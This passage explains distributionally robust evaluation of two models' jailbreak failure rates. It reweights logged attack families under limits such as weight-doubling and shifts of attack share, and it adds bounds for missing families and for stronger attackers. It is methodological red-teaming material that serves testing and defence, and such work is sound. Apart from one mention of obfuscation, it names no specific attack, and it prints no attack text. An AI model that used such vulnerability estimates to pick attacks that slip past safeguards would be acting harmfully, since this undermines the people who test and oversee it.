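So if no weight more than doubles, Model 1's rate rises from 0.025 to at most 0.040. The same weights give Model 2 its highest rate, 0.047, and Model 1 remains the safer choice. A larger limit eventually changes the answer:

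| Highest allowed weight | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The logged weight | 0.025 | 0.038 |
| 2 times the logged weight | 0.040 | 0.047 |
| 3 times | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| 5 times | 0.085 | 0.072 |
| 10 times | 0.160 | 0.114 |
| 50 times | 0.400 | 0.250 |

If no increase is allowed, the result is the ordinary average, and if a 50-fold increase is allowed, C can take all the weight, which gives the minimax result. The models' ranking reverses when the allowed increase is about threefold, so someone choosing between them has to decide whether the weights could be wrong by more than that.

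Statisticians call this approach distributionally robust evaluation. The tester reports the worst average failure rate over a set of distributions close to the reference distribution, rather than a single average. When each weight can at most double, this worst average equals the average failure rate over the worst half of the logged attacks. That half includes all the attacks from B and C, which make up 10% of the total, and enough attacks from A to make up another 40% of the total.

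The tester can also define "close" by letting a fixed share of all attacks move between families. If 5% of attacks move from A to C, Model 1's rate becomes 0.045 and Model 2's becomes 0.049. This move more than triples C's weight, which the doubling rule forbids, but leaves B's unchanged. Limiting the share that moves suits a tester worried about a sudden switch to one newly popular attack, while limiting the change in each weight suits a tester with general doubts about the logs.

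Past changes in the logs can guide the choice of limit, though no formula gives its size. If no family's share has grown by more than half from one quarter to the next, doubling is a cautious limit for the next quarter. That limit would be far too small for a tester who took the weights from benchmarks, because obfuscation was about 13 times as common in the contest templates as in the benchmark ones. A new model or a newly published jailbreak can also change the mix faster than it changed in any past quarter.

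Limits on weights don't account for attack families missing from the list, because doubling a weight of zero still gives zero. The tester can set aside a share of attacks for the missing families and assume that all of those attacks succeed. If they make up at most 1% of attacks, Model 1's highest rate is 0.99 × 0.040 + 0.01, or about 0.050.

That figure still assumes that real attackers succeed as often within each family as the test's attacker did. If they could succeed up to twice as often, the limit becomes 0.99 × 0.080 + 0.01, or about 0.089. Doubt about the attackers' skill adds 0.039 to the limit, compared with 0.015 for doubt about the weights. This tester would probably learn more by trying a stronger attacker within each family than by refining the weights.
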